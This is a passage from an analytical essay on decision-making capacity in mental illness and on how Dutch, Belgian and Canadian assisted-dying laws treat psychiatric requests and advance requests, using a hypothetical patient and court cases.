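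*Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia. Clinicians judged that 24 had diminished capacity, compared with 25 when capacity was assessed using the MacCAT-T. The totals are close, but the two methods may have identified different women. The MacCAT-T also scores each ability without an official pass mark, so someone has to decide how low a score is too low.

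### Values that come from an illness

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues interviewed ten patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21. Most did well on the MacCAT-T, a test of capacity to make treatment decisions. They understood that they might die and could reason about it, but some cared more about being thin than about staying alive, and some partly attributed this to their illness. Tan and Hope suggested that such "pathological values" might undermine a person's ability to decide even if her reasoning is intact, as when a patient refuses to eat because she wants above all to be thin.

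The philosopher Carl Elliott raised a similar worry about depression. A depressed person may understand the risks of an experiment and not care what happens to her. A clinician named Goldberg reported the case of Jim, a depressed man who refused dialysis and met all four MacArthur criteria. Jim also said that his wish to die was out of character and that he might see things differently without the "fog" of his depression. His psychiatrist didn't think he was fit to refuse, but she couldn't use the criteria to explain why.

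In Canada, the prospect of assisted dying for mental illness alone has prompted calls for a broader test. Under a 2025 proposal, assessors would consider evaluative factors as well as cognitive ones. They would ask whether the decision fits values the patient recognises as her own, how she came to hold those values, and whether she can tell a coherent story about any change in them. Values that were new, or that the assessor disliked, wouldn't count against her. If she couldn't explain the change, the assessor could help her explore it and then reassess her.

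Ana could easily pass this test for her writing, because she tried it when she couldn't run and found that she loved it. She might fail it for her wish to die if she could say only that life had always been pointless, since her friends remember how happy she was after a race. But she might also tell a coherent story in which pain took away running, then her friends, and finally any hope of improvement. Depression could have caused that loss of hope, and an articulate patient could still tell the story well. Ratcliffe warns that the reasons people give aren't always what produced their decision.

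The proposal would also treat decisions that stem from a mental disorder as inauthentic until someone shows otherwise. Patients with a diagnosis would then have to show that their decisions deserve the trust that everyone else's get by default.

In *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness* (Zürcher, 2022), Tobias Zürcher judges a decision by whether it expresses what the person fundamentally cares about, not by whether illness helped to produce it. He notes that we don't choose most of what we love, and that a parent's love is no less free for having causes outside the parent's control. 39 Essex Chambers quote a woman with anorexia, known as AB, who made this claim about her own decision. She accepted that her illness was a "bullying and powerful voice" but insisted that "the voice making this particular decision is mine". The judge found that she lacked capacity to decide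 about tube feeding, but ruled that forcing it on her wasn't in her best interests.

Zürcher is right that showing illness caused a wish doesn't settle the matter. But his account doesn't require a person's motives to reflect the world particularly well, so it is too permissive about what Ana wants when she is most ill. If she wants to die because she can't conceive of recovering, her wish might fit everything she now cares about and still rest on a failure to see what is possible.

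One of the two main objections to a values test is that it would make capacity depend on diagnosis again. Critics argue that only a psychiatrist could say whether a value was pathological, and a psychiatrist who had diagnosed anorexia would already have classed the pursuit of thinness as a symptom. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that existing assessments are already circular in this way because they presume incapacity from the illness itself.

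The other objection is that assessors would impose their own values. If MacDonald had been allowed to ask whether C's horror of ageing was pathological, he might well have ordered dialysis. The Canadian proposal would have protected her better than Tan and Hope's because, according to her daughters, she had cared about youth and glamour all her life.

However, values still affect assessments even though the official test leaves them out. The philosopher Natalie Banner argues that anyone who judges whether a patient has "weighed" a fact already has a view about how much it should matter. The psychiatrist who assessed C wanted her to reach a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position", and MacDonald worried that this standard, which many people with no psychiatric history would fail to meet, was too high.

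For depression, assessors can do a lot before they need to judge anyone's values. They can ask whether Ana can describe a future in which treatment helped, and what she thinks her death would do to her sister. The man with prostate cancer in Berens and Kim's report had believed his sister wouldn't care about his decision, which was a factual mistake rather than an unusual value. Anorexia is harder to assess because a patient may have every fact right. Even then, evidence that she can't act on her own wishes is a better reason to overrule her than the opinion that she wants the wrong thing.

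### Should riskier choices require more capacity?

Many doctors and ethicists use a sliding scale, on which a patient needs more capacity to make a riskier choice. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock wrote an influential defence of it, and Lord Donaldson endorsed something similar in a 1992 English case about a blood transfusion. On this scale, Ana would need little capacity to refuse a painkiller for a headache but a great deal to refuse a life-saving operation.

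The scale is easiest to defend as a way of balancing two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that Ana can't make a particular decision. If her doctor defers to her and she couldn't make it, the harm is *H*. If he overrules her and she could, the wrong is *W*. Overruling her has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, he should overrule her only when *p*, the probability that she can't decide, is above 50%. If wrongly deferring is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. He would then overrule a patient who had a 75% chance of being able to decide. Someone who thinks people have a right to make their own fatal mistakes will find this hard to accept, and could reply that *W* also grows when the decision matters more to the patient.

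English law applies the same standard, the balance of probabilities, whether the patient is refusing a plaster or a kidney machine, and MacDonald held that a fatal outcome is not in itself evidence of incapacity. Judges may still want more thorough evidence when a life is at stake. In E's case, Jackson wouldn't rely on her earlier written refusal of treatment without a full assessment of her capacity from the time she signed it.

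The philosopher Mark Wicclair and other critics object that the sliding scale produces a strange asymmetry. Because taking the antidepressants is fairly safe for Ana and refusing them could be dangerous, she could have enough capacity to say yes but not enough to say no, although both answers require her to understand the same facts. In practice, her doctors would question her abilities only when she disagreed with them.

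When a decision is risky, it makes more sense to assess the person's capacity more carefully than to require more capacity. It also makes sense to assess risky consent as carefully as risky refusal. Defenders of a higher requirement can reply that dangerous decisions are often harder to make. Some are, but a complicated choice between two safe drugs may take more thought than a simple refusal of a life-saving transfusion.

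### Supporting a decision instead of replacing it

Under all these tests, some people lose the right to decide. The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities offers an alternative. Article 12 recognises that disabled people, including those with long-term mental illness, have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to give them the support they need to exercise that capacity.

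In a 2014 interpretation of the convention, the committee that monitors it rejected functional tests as a ground for removing anyone's right to decide, because states apply them mainly to disabled people and nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind. The committee also called on states to replace decisions based on "best interests". It said that if helpers have made real efforts and still can't find out what a person wants, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

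Support can be ordinary: Ana could have Ben sit with her while a nurse explains the programme, take a week to think, and talk to someone who has completed it. The English Act also requires practicable help, but if that help fails, it allows someone else to decide for her. On the committee's interpretation, supporters keep helping and never decide for her.

This works well when a person is confused, frightened or short of information, but it is harder when she wants incompatible things. *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (Arbuthnot, 2025) concerns a 25-year-old woman with anorexia, autism and an extreme avoidance of demands. Patricia said repeatedly that she wanted to live, but she wouldn't take in enough calories to survive. In 2023 another judge, Mr Justice Moor, had reason to believe that she lacked capacity, yet largely followed her wishes. He ruled out tube feeding under restraint,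 partly because she had promised to eat more and had raised her intake from 700 to 1,200 calories a day within a week.

By March 2025 Patricia weighed about 19 kg. Arbuthnot noted that people with anorexia don't always lack capacity, and that Patricia had sometimes been able to conduct the earlier proceedings. After hearing unchallenged evidence that the brain shrinks as the illness takes hold, she found that Patricia now lacked capacity, and lifted the 2023 orders so that doctors could decide what treatment to give. UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) quotes Arbuthnot's observation that Patricia wanted to walk again and travel, and that her refusal to gain weight was preventing it.

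The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed distinguishing the convention's two terms, so that a person's "will" is her settled commitments and her "preferences" are what she wants at the moment. If Patricia's supporters follow her will, they may have to feed her while she fights them, which looks much like the substituted decision the committee wants to abolish. Following her preference instead may mean letting her die even though she has said she wants to live. More support before the crisis might have prevented the conflict, but it doesn't settle which wish they should follow once the conflict exists.

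The two approaches differ less than one might expect on Ana's refusal of rehabilitation. On the committee's interpretation, her refusal would stand. Under the English Act, her doctors could in principle prove that she was unable to weigh the programme and decide that attending was in her best interests, but even a court order couldn't make her try to do the exercises.

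## How have assisted-dying laws treated requests that arise from suffering?

Ana's last wish is to die. Helping her would be illegal in most countries, but a few allow assisted dying, in which a clinician ends a patient's life at her request or helps her to end it herself. In the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, the request must be based on suffering, so doctors would have to refuse a contented person who wanted to die. But the suffering that qualifies Ana's request is also the main reason to doubt it, because suffering can leave someone unable to imagine recovering, and then she may not have weighed death against any alternative.

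A law can avoid this problem by basing eligibility on something other than suffering. Oregon's, in force since 1997, requires a prognosis of six months or less, whether or not the patient is suffering. Ana wouldn't qualify, since she could live with back pain for another forty years. Where eligibility does depend on suffering, lawmakers have had to decide whether to include people whose suffering comes from a mental illness. The Netherlands and Belgium accept some of these people's requests, while Canada accepts none, although its Parliament has set three different dates to begin accepting them.

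### The Dutch and Belgian conditions

The Dutch position goes back to the case of Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who helped a 50-year-old woman to die in 1991. She had no physical illness, but both her sons had died and she didn't want treatment for her grief. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that suffering doesn't need a physical cause, but it convicted Chabot because no independent doctor had examined the woman. It added that mental suffering isn't hopeless, in principle, if the patient has freely refused a realistic way of relieving it.

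Assisted-dying laws took effect in the Netherlands and Belgium in 2002. The request must be voluntary and well considered, and these are the other main conditions, with Canada's for comparison:

| | Netherlands | Belgium | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Unbearable, with no prospect of improvement | Constant and unbearable, from a serious and incurable disorder | Intolerable to the patient, from a serious and incurable condition, with irreversible decline |
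| Untried treatment | Doctor and patient agree that no reasonable alternative remains | The same | Nothing can relieve the suffering in a way the patient finds acceptable |
| Other opinions | An independent doctor, and a psychiatrist in psychiatric cases | Two doctors if death isn't near, one of them a psychiatrist or other relevant specialist | Two independent practitioners, and someone with expertise in the condition if death isn't near |
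| Mental illness alone | Can qualify | Can qualify | Excluded |

The row on untried treatment matters most for Ana, who has refused a rehabilitation programme with a 40% chance of helping. A Dutch doctor could call the programme a reasonable alternative and refuse her request. Under the Canadian wording, the patient decides which treatments are acceptable. In evidence to the Canadian parliament's Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying, which published *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (2026), the psychiatrist Jim van Os criticised this difference, saying that a Canadian doctor can't insist on trying other options first. Mona Gupta, a psychiatrist who supports access, replied that refusing treatment doesn't make anyone automatically eligible, because assessors must still find the condition incurable. That is a real safeguard, but if Ana refuses rehabilitation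 because she can't picture getting better, the same hopelessness produces both her request and part of the evidence that nothing else would help.

### The numbers, and the young

In 2025 Dutch doctors reported 10,341 assisted deaths, about 6% of all deaths in the country. In 174 of these cases, they gave one or more psychiatric conditions as the ground. A letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house, put the psychiatric cases at 138 in 2023 and 219 in 2024, so the number rose by 59% in 2024 and fell by about a fifth in 2025.

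Patients under 30 accounted for 22 psychiatric cases in 2023, 30 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Van Os told the committee that assisted deaths among young people had grown by about 500% in five years. His figures ran only to 2024, and the numbers are too small for either the rise or the later fall to reliably predict next year's. According to Quell (2026), in *Euthanasia accounts for nearly 6% of Dutch deaths, report finds*, 45 people under 30 had an assisted death on any ground in 2024. The 30 psychiatric cases were therefore about two thirds of the total for this age group. Because 26 different doctors reported those 30 cases, a few permissive doctors can't account for them.

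In Belgium, assisted deaths reached 4% of all deaths in 2025, according to official figures reported in The Catholic Herald's *Belgium’s euthanasia rate more than doubles in five years, report finds* (2026). Breizh-Info's *Belgique : l'euthanasie représente désormais 4 % des décès* (2026) gives the federal commission's total as 4,486. About a quarter of these people (1,117) were not expected to die soon, but many of them had physical illnesses, so the number of psychiatric cases is much lower.

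### Who died, and who changed their minds

Kim, De Vries and Peteet (2016) analysed 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014, using the Dutch review committees' published summaries. Of these patients, 70% were women, 52% had attempted suicide and 80% had spent time in a psychiatric hospital. Depression was the main problem in 55%. The summaries described 56% as lonely or socially isolated, and more than half had refused some form of treatment.

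Doctors had earlier refused 21 of the 66 patients. Three of those patients later got the same doctor's agreement, and the other 18 found a new doctor, usually through a clinic that specialised in such requests. Doctors disagreed with each other in 16 cases, and seven patients had no independent psychiatric assessment. The review committees found fault with one case.

A patient whose doctor objects to assisted dying on principle needs to be able to ask another doctor, but asking more doctors also raises the chance of a wrongful approval. If three doctors judged a patient independently, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving her, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The true figure would be lower because real doctors read each other's notes, but a law that requires only one willing doctor and a consultation is still more permissive than you would expect from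 any single doctor's judgement.

Kim and colleagues could study only people who had died. Thienpont and colleagues (2015) followed everyone who asked, in a series of 100 Belgian psychiatric patients whom Thienpont herself had seen between 2007 and 2011. Of these, 77 were women, and 90 had more than one disorder. At the end of 2012 their situations were as follows:

| | Request accepted | Request not accepted |
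|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 35 | 0 |
| Suicide | 2 | 4 |
| Death from another cause | 0 | 2 |
| Alive, no longer pursuing the request | 10 | 38 |
| Alive, request unresolved | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 48 | 52 |

Nearly half of the people who had asked to die were alive and no longer pursuing it. Doctors had accepted the requests of eight of them, agreeing that nothing could relieve their suffering. These eight put off dying because knowing they had the option relieved some of that suffering and gave them enough peace of mind to go on living.

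Supporters of access can cite these findings as evidence that taking a request seriously helps people to live, while opponents can argue that if eight accepted patients found life bearable after all, some of the 35 who died might have too. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which side is right. It also provides almost no evidence about people whom doctors refuse. The 38 withdrew before anyone reached a decision, and a person who changes her mind is in a very different position from one who still wants to die and is refused.

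### Canada's postponed expansion

In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition. Parliament legalised it in 2016 for people nearing death and in 2021 for people who were not. The 2021 law excluded mental illness, but the exclusion was due to end in March 2023. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) describes how Parliament extended it twice, first to March 2024 and then to 17 March 2027.

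The parliamentary committee reported in June 2026, after hearing 44 witnesses. It found them as divided as in its previous inquiry, and recommended indefinitely excluding people whose only condition is a mental illness from assisted dying. Three senators, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026), disagreed in *Dissenting Report*. They complained that more than two thirds of the witnesses had publicly opposed making this group eligible, and that many offered opinion instead of peer-reviewed evidence. They wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court whether the exclusion is constitutional. Their complaint about balance seems fair, but they go too far in saying that clinicians who assess and approve requests were absent, since the main report quotes two, Stefanie Green and Gordon Gubitz, at some length.

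The government followed the majority and introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October 2026. Earlier bills had postponed the expansion, but this one removes the date, so the exclusion would last until a future Parliament changed it (Magennis and Carlson, *Breaking down Bill C-41*, 2026). The bill would also allow some people to request an assisted death in advance, before dementia or a similar illness takes away their capacity. In November the House of Commons voted 225 to 89 to send it to the justice committee (The Canadian Press, *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*, 2026). It was still there on 25 November, when the BC Humanist Association urged supporters to write in against the exclusion (*Remove Exclusion*). Unless both houses pass the bill before 17 March 2027, people with mental illness alone will become eligible on that day.

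### Equal treatment

In Canada, someone who has suffered unbearably for twenty years, and for whom no treatment has worked, may qualify for an assisted death if the cause is a nerve disease, but not if it is depression alone, however carefully they are assessed. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues that rights to liberty and equality still apply when the source of someone's suffering is psychiatric.

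Gupta pointed out to the committee that Canadian law already lets a person with cancer and depression request an assisted death, even if she has been suicidal in the past, and relies on assessors to determine whether her depression is behind the request. If assessors can do that for her, Gupta argued, it is hard to see why they couldn't do it for someone with depression alone. The Canadian Psychiatric Association (2026), which takes no position on eligibility, likewise warns against assuming that people with mental disorders can't make decisions.

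Kerri Froc, a law professor, answered that Parliament may draw a line if mental illness raises special problems of prognosis and suicidality. The dispute then depends on whether those problems really are special, which an appeal to equality can't settle. Equality also doesn't determine whether a country should allow both kinds of request or refuse both. A United Nations committee on disability rights has recommended that Canada stop offering assisted dying to people who aren't near death, because only disabled people in that group qualify. Under that proposal Ana and the person with nerve disease would both be refused, and neither could complain that the other had been treated better. In *Bill C-39*, its statement on the first postponement, Department of Justice Canada argued that both prohibiting and permitting assisted dying for mental illness could be constitutional.

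Supporters also compare these requests with refusals of life-saving treatment, which doctors already accept from some people with mental disorders. The comparison shows that assessors can sometimes establish that such patients have capacity. It doesn't show that assessors can tell who is incurable, because a patient doesn't have to show that she is incurable to refuse treatment. The woman who prized a life that "sparkles" could refuse dialysis even though her kidneys might well have recovered.

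### Can anyone know that it won't get better?

Sanjeev Sockalingam, of Canada's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, told the committee that psychiatrists have no established criteria for calling a mental illness irremediable. The Canadian Psychiatric Association published guidance in March 2026, drawing on 25 outside experts. Under it, assessors review which treatments a person has tried, for how long and with what results, and ask why the person hasn't tried others. Sockalingam objected that this describes a process without supplying criteria, which means two assessors could follow every step and still disagree.

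The disagreement is partly about what "irremediable" means. If it means that no treatment could ever work, nobody can establish it for depression, or for many physical illnesses. If it means that no remaining treatment has a realistic chance of working, a psychiatrist can often make an informed estimate. Suppose that one in ten people who have been severely depressed for twenty years, and have tried every standard treatment, will recover within five years. A psychiatrist who predicts that each of them won't recover will be right 90% of the time, but ten of every hundred would have recovered, and nobody could have identified those ten beforehand.

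People who accept those figures can still disagree about the law. Opponents think the ten deaths are too many because they can't be reversed. Supporters point to the other ninety, who would go on suffering, and may add that a capable person has the right to decide whether a one-in-ten chance is worth waiting for. That argument is good if she can weigh the chance. If she can't imagine being among the ten, the decision has in effect passed to her doctors, who need better evidence about her prospects than her conviction.

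The real figure is unknown, and it can't be worked out from the personal stories on each side. Karin Neufeld, a psychiatrist, described a man who she thinks would have met the criteria and who now wants to live. John Scully, whose statement a campaign group read out, has been admitted to seven psychiatric hospitals over thirty years and says nothing has helped. These cases show that a careful assessor could be wrong and that treatment can fail for decades. To estimate the figure, researchers would need to follow many people whose conditions doctors had judged irremediable but who didn't have an assisted death.

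Physical prognoses can be wrong too, as when the Broadmoor patient survived without an amputation. But doctors can scan a tumour and watch it grow, and they have no comparable test for depression. Mental illness usually involves more uncertainty, though some physical conditions involve at least as much, as we'll see with Ana's back.

### When wanting to die is part of the illness

Thoughts of death are among the symptoms that psychiatrists use to diagnose depression. Pierre Gagnon, a psychiatrist, told the committee that this distinguishes mental from physical illness. A cancer patient may wish to die because of her cancer, but doctors don't use that wish to diagnose it.

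Taken as a rule, his point would disqualify too many people. If wanting to die were enough to show that a depressed person couldn't validly ask to die, no depressed person's request could succeed, whatever her reasons. The judge in E's anorexia case noticed the same "Catch-22". To avoid it in either case, an assessor needs separate evidence that the illness has impaired the decision.

The Canadian guidance has assessors distinguish among a reaction to a crisis, a symptom of a psychiatric condition and a reasoned wish to die, and bars them from assessing anyone in an acute suicidal crisis. These rules should screen out brief wishes to die. It is less clear how an assessor would tell a symptom from a reasoned wish in someone who has been depressed for years, since a wish can be both. Ana might have a symptom that makes death attractive and also a sound argument that her life will stay painful.

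Some figures suggest how much the two groups overlap. Allison Crawford, chief medical officer of Canada's suicide crisis helpline, reported to the committee that 7% of its calls and texts mention assisted dying. Of the people who mentioned it, 74% had thought about suicide in the previous two days, compared with 48% of other users. But people who contact a crisis line may differ a great deal from those who apply to a doctor for an assisted death. Brian Mishara, a professor, cited research that over 90% of Canadians who die by suicide had, or could have had, a psychiatric diagnosis, but that figure doesn't measure what proportion of psychiatric patients who request an assisted death are unable to decide.

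Witnesses also disagreed about whether legal access prevents suicides. Guillaume Barbès-Morin, a psychiatrist, feared that people whom nobody listens to will take their own lives, and Lilian Thorpe had seen requests lead patients into treatment that improved their lives. Van Os estimated that ten young people would have to undergo euthanasia to prevent one suicide. If he is right, suicide prevention is a poor justification for the practice, but his estimate is not evidence against its defenders' main argument, which is that euthanasia relieves suffering.

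### Poverty and missing care

A person may have a treatable illness but no doctor to treat it. Witnesses cited findings to the committee that 41% of Canadian adults with a mental illness said their needs were met only partially or not at all, and that one in ten people waited at least six months for mental health care. Sandip Singh Gandham, a physician, warned that poverty, isolation and poor housing can drive requests for assisted death, in which case the suffering is real but a social response might relieve it.

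Terlazzo's test for adaptive preferences explains the worry well. Someone who asks to die while on a waiting list hasn't rejected treatment, because nobody has offered it to her. Under the Canadian guidance, a person whose suffering comes solely or mainly from social factors doesn't qualify. But medical and social causes can be hard to separate. If Ana loses her job because of her pain, and then her insurance and her physiotherapy, it would be artificial to ask whether illness or poverty is the main cause of her suffering.

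Supporters of access point to evidence that poverty isn't driving requests. Gupta said that recipients in Canada tend to be white and better off. Jocelyn Downie, a law professor, said that well over 90% of disabled recipients had access to disability support. This evidence is limited because figures for all recipients mostly describe dying patients. Only 4.4% of Canada's assisted deaths in 2024 (732 people) involved someone whose natural death wasn't reasonably foreseeable. Women made up 57% of those 732 people. Elizabeth Sheehy, another law professor, links women's mental illness to male violence, while Daphne Gilbert replies that women are more likely to develop chronic conditions and less likely to die from them. Both explanations could be partly true.

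Refusing a request for assisted dying doesn't provide the care a person lacks. A woman whom the law excludes may stay on the same waiting list, still suffering. Her situation is a strong reason to fund treatment and to find out what she would want if she had it, but it doesn't show that excluding her helps her in the meantime. In the Netherlands, the member of parliament Boomsma proposed a motion to investigate whether the state of mental health care affects requests from people under 30 (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The government advised against it and pointed to research already under way.

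### Would severe pain raise the same doubts?

Ana's back pain could now qualify her for an assisted death in Canada, if assessors found it incurable and her decline advanced and irreversible. But several of the doubts about depression also apply to her pain. Scans often show no clear cause for chronic back pain, and her doctors can't tell her whether hers will last. Chronic pain drains attention and may make people less willing to make an effort. Access to good pain treatment also depends on where people live and what they can pay.

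Physical pain differs from some psychiatric illnesses in that wanting to die isn't a symptom of it. A person in severe pain may want relief so much because she understands perfectly well what it would be like. The strongest doubts about psychiatric requests come from hopelessness, which a patient in pain may or may not have. This fits the research on terminal illness mentioned earlier, in which hopelessness predicted a wish to die more consistently than pain did.

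But doctors can't find hopelessness if they don't look for it. Of the 732 Canadians who had assisted deaths in 2024 but weren't near death, reports listed a mental illness alongside the main condition for only 13, or 1.8%. Aaron and colleagues estimated that 39.3% of adults with chronic pain have depression. The 732 had many different conditions, and practitioners don't have to report every diagnosis, so a health official advised the committee to treat the 1.8% figure with caution. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many cases of depression go unrecorded, and perhaps unexamined.

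Bill C-41 would make the distinction between physical and mental illness more important. According to the Department of Justice Canada, someone with both couldn't use the mental illness to meet any part of the definition of a grievous and irremediable condition. Ana's assessors would therefore have to decide whether her back alone causes intolerable suffering. She has never had to separate her back pain from her mental illness, and on a night when pain keeps her awake and she thinks nothing will ever improve, she may not be able to say which one she can't bear.

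## Whose wishes count when the earlier, present and recovered self disagree?

At thirty-five, while training for a marathon, Ana told her sister that she would rather be dead than live as an invalid. If she is now forty-two, with a bad back and a good life, nobody would hold her to that. But if she is depressed and asks to die, her sister may treat the old remark as confirmation. In both cases, the remark came from someone who knew very little about living in pain.

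Ana's sister is looking for a version of Ana whose wishes deserve more trust than her present ones. She could look to Ana before the illness, Ana as she will be later, or Ana as she would be if she were well and fully informed. While the present Ana has capacity, the law generally lets her decide and treats the wishes of the other versions as evidence at most. Philosophers have therefore argued about the earlier self mainly in cases of dementia, where the present person can no longer decide and someone else has to judge how much weight her earlier wishes should carry.

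### The self before illness

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student visited. She read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she repeatedly painted the same picture. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

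Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should respect the document. He argues that people have a right to run their own lives, even when they judge their own interests poorly, because it lets them live by their own convictions. In his view, Margo has lost the ability this right protects, because she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Her earlier decision stands because she didn't withdraw it while she was still capable of doing so. He calls the right to bind one's later, incapable self "precedent autonomy".

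For Dworkin, the right stops when a competent patient changes his mind. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and then, bleeding and frightened but still competent, begs for one. Dworkin thinks the doctors must give it to him. If he begged for it only after losing his capacity, the signed refusal would still govern.

Dworkin also argues from Margo's welfare. Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good. Margo's enjoyment of painting serves an experiential interest, while being remembered as an independent woman might be a critical one. On Dworkin's view, a person's convictions partly determine her critical interests, and when she no longer has convictions about her life as a whole,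 we should look to those she used to have.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replies that the woman who signed the document knew little about what dementia would be like for her. Someone with cancer can learn from her illness and change her instructions, but Margo has lost the chance to do that. Dresser also doubts Dworkin's apparent assumption that most people live by a grand conception of their lives, since many take things a day at a time. She thinks a patient's interests depend on what that patient can still care about. If Margo no longer understands independence, letting her die of pneumonia does nothing for her and deprives her of a life she enjoys.

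Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but thinks his standard is too demanding. She argued in 1999 that to value something, a person must be able to give some reason why it is worthwhile and recognise that she could be wrong about it, but doesn't need a view of her whole life. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still do this, so Jaworska would treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. In later work she requires only a stable pattern of caring about something.

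Franklin-Hall tests these views on less dramatic cases than Margo's. Ms. Bell, who has dementia, used to think it important to keep her family's heirlooms. Now she delights in giving them to neighbours, and when her daughter reminds her how she used to feel, she makes a joke and changes the subject. On Jaworska's later view, Ms. Bell clearly still cares about making other people happy, so her present outlook determines what is good for her. Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin and Jaworska both disregard a person's past values until she loses some ability, and then bring them in all at once. If those values mattered all along, it is unclear why they should count only after the loss.

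Franklin-Hall would take each value separately and ask whether the person has revised it or merely lost it. Revising a value requires being able to understand what one used to care about and why. If Ms. Bell can still do that, she has changed her mind about the heirlooms. If she can't, her last real judgement is still that they should stay in the family, and it counts alongside the pleasure she takes in giving. Another of his cases, Mr. Amato, once thought privacy essential to a dignified life and now wanders half-dressed around his care home. Staff could help him button his shirt without spoiling his day. No such compromise is possible in deciding whether to treat Margo's pneumonia, and Franklin-Hall deliberately says little about decisions of that kind.

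His question is also worth asking about Ana. She can explain exactly what she loved about running, and she has let it go, so her past love of it is no reason for her to run now. On her worst nights she can't remember ever having enjoyed her friends, but she hasn't reconsidered those friendships and found them worthless, so her old affection is still a reason to keep them going. That reason concerns what would be good for her, not who decides, so she can still cancel a visit if she has decision-making capacity.

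### Asking in advance for an assisted death

Dutch judges have had to decide how much an earlier self can authorise. A 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's had written that she did not want to live in a home for people with dementia, and that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. After she moved into a nursing home, she often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was too soon. Her doctor concluded she could no longer decide, and in April 2016 put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. During the euthanasia the woman tried to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

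Prosecutors charged the doctor, a court acquitted her in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient whose dementia is too advanced for her to express her will, if the case meets the law's other conditions, including unbearable suffering. The doctor may look beyond the literal wording to work out what the patient meant, and need not ask her to confirm the request if she no longer understands the question. But the doctor must watch for behaviour or remarks that show the patient's situation is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

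The woman had asked to die when she herself judged that it was time, but she then lost the ability to make that judgement. Taken literally, her request could never have taken effect. Her doctor and family acted on their interpretation of what she would have thought, so they were not simply obeying her earlier self.

Canada's Criminal Code requires a person to have capacity immediately before an assisted death, according to a Government of Canada document. The only exception is for people who are close to death and whom assessors have already approved, with a date set. Quebec has nevertheless accepted advance requests since October 2024. According to the Government of Quebec's *Advance request for medical aid in dying*, only someone already diagnosed with a serious, incurable illness that leads to incapacity can make a request. She must describe the symptoms that will count as her consent,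 and a clinician must be able to observe them. By 31 October 2025 the register held 1,752 requests, according to Government of Quebec statistics.

The federal Bill C-41 would permit advance requests in any province that passes its own law for them. Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD*, list Alberta and Saskatchewan as unwilling to allow them.

Neither Quebec's law nor the bill would have let clinicians end Margo's life on the basis of her document, because she was happy. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the person must be suffering intolerably when she dies, even if everything she described has come about. Quebec likewise requires two clinicians to agree that she appears to be suffering unbearably. These rules give the present self a say, which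 Dworkin's argument does not. However, she may be unable to describe how she feels, in which case clinicians have to infer it from her behaviour.

She can also resist, and in Quebec a refusal cancels the request. Magennis and Carlson add that clinicians there may assess whether an apparent refusal really is one, since a person may just be flinching at the needle. The Canadian Press' *Canada Bill Would Ban MAID for Mental Illness, Allow Advance Requests* (2026) quotes the federal bill's rule, which covers refusal or resistance "by words, sounds or gestures". After that, nobody can use the request again.

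So a person needs capacity to make the request but not to stop it. Someone persuaded by Dworkin could object that this defeats the purpose, because people write such requests for the stage at which they won't understand what is happening. But there is a good reason for the rule. If clinicians wrongly stop, the patient goes on suffering but they can still try to relieve it, whereas if they wrongly continue, they kill someone who may have been trying to tell them that she wants to live. It is harder to defend making the cancellation permanent, because a woman who pushes a nurse away once, in fright, loses a request that she no longer has the capacity to make again.

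Clinicians may also never read her earlier wishes. Magennis and Carlson point out that Quebec lets people name a "trusted third person" to make sure clinicians know about the request, and requires clinicians to check the register when such a patient loses capacity. The federal bill contains neither provision.

### Binding oneself before the next episode

People don't recover from dementia, so Margo will never be able to tell anyone whether they were right to follow her document. People with bipolar disorder usually recover from an episode and can then say what they think of how others treated them. Some want to write a self-binding directive, in which they ask others to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law provides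 for such directives in psychiatric care.

In 2017, Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom with bipolar disorder online about self-binding directives. Of the 932 respondents, 565 explained their views in their own words. Of these, 463 (82%) favoured the directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected them. The main reason for support, given by 411 people, was that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Some who rejected the directives thought their wishes when unwell were also valid, and others worried about human rights or how a directive would work in practice.

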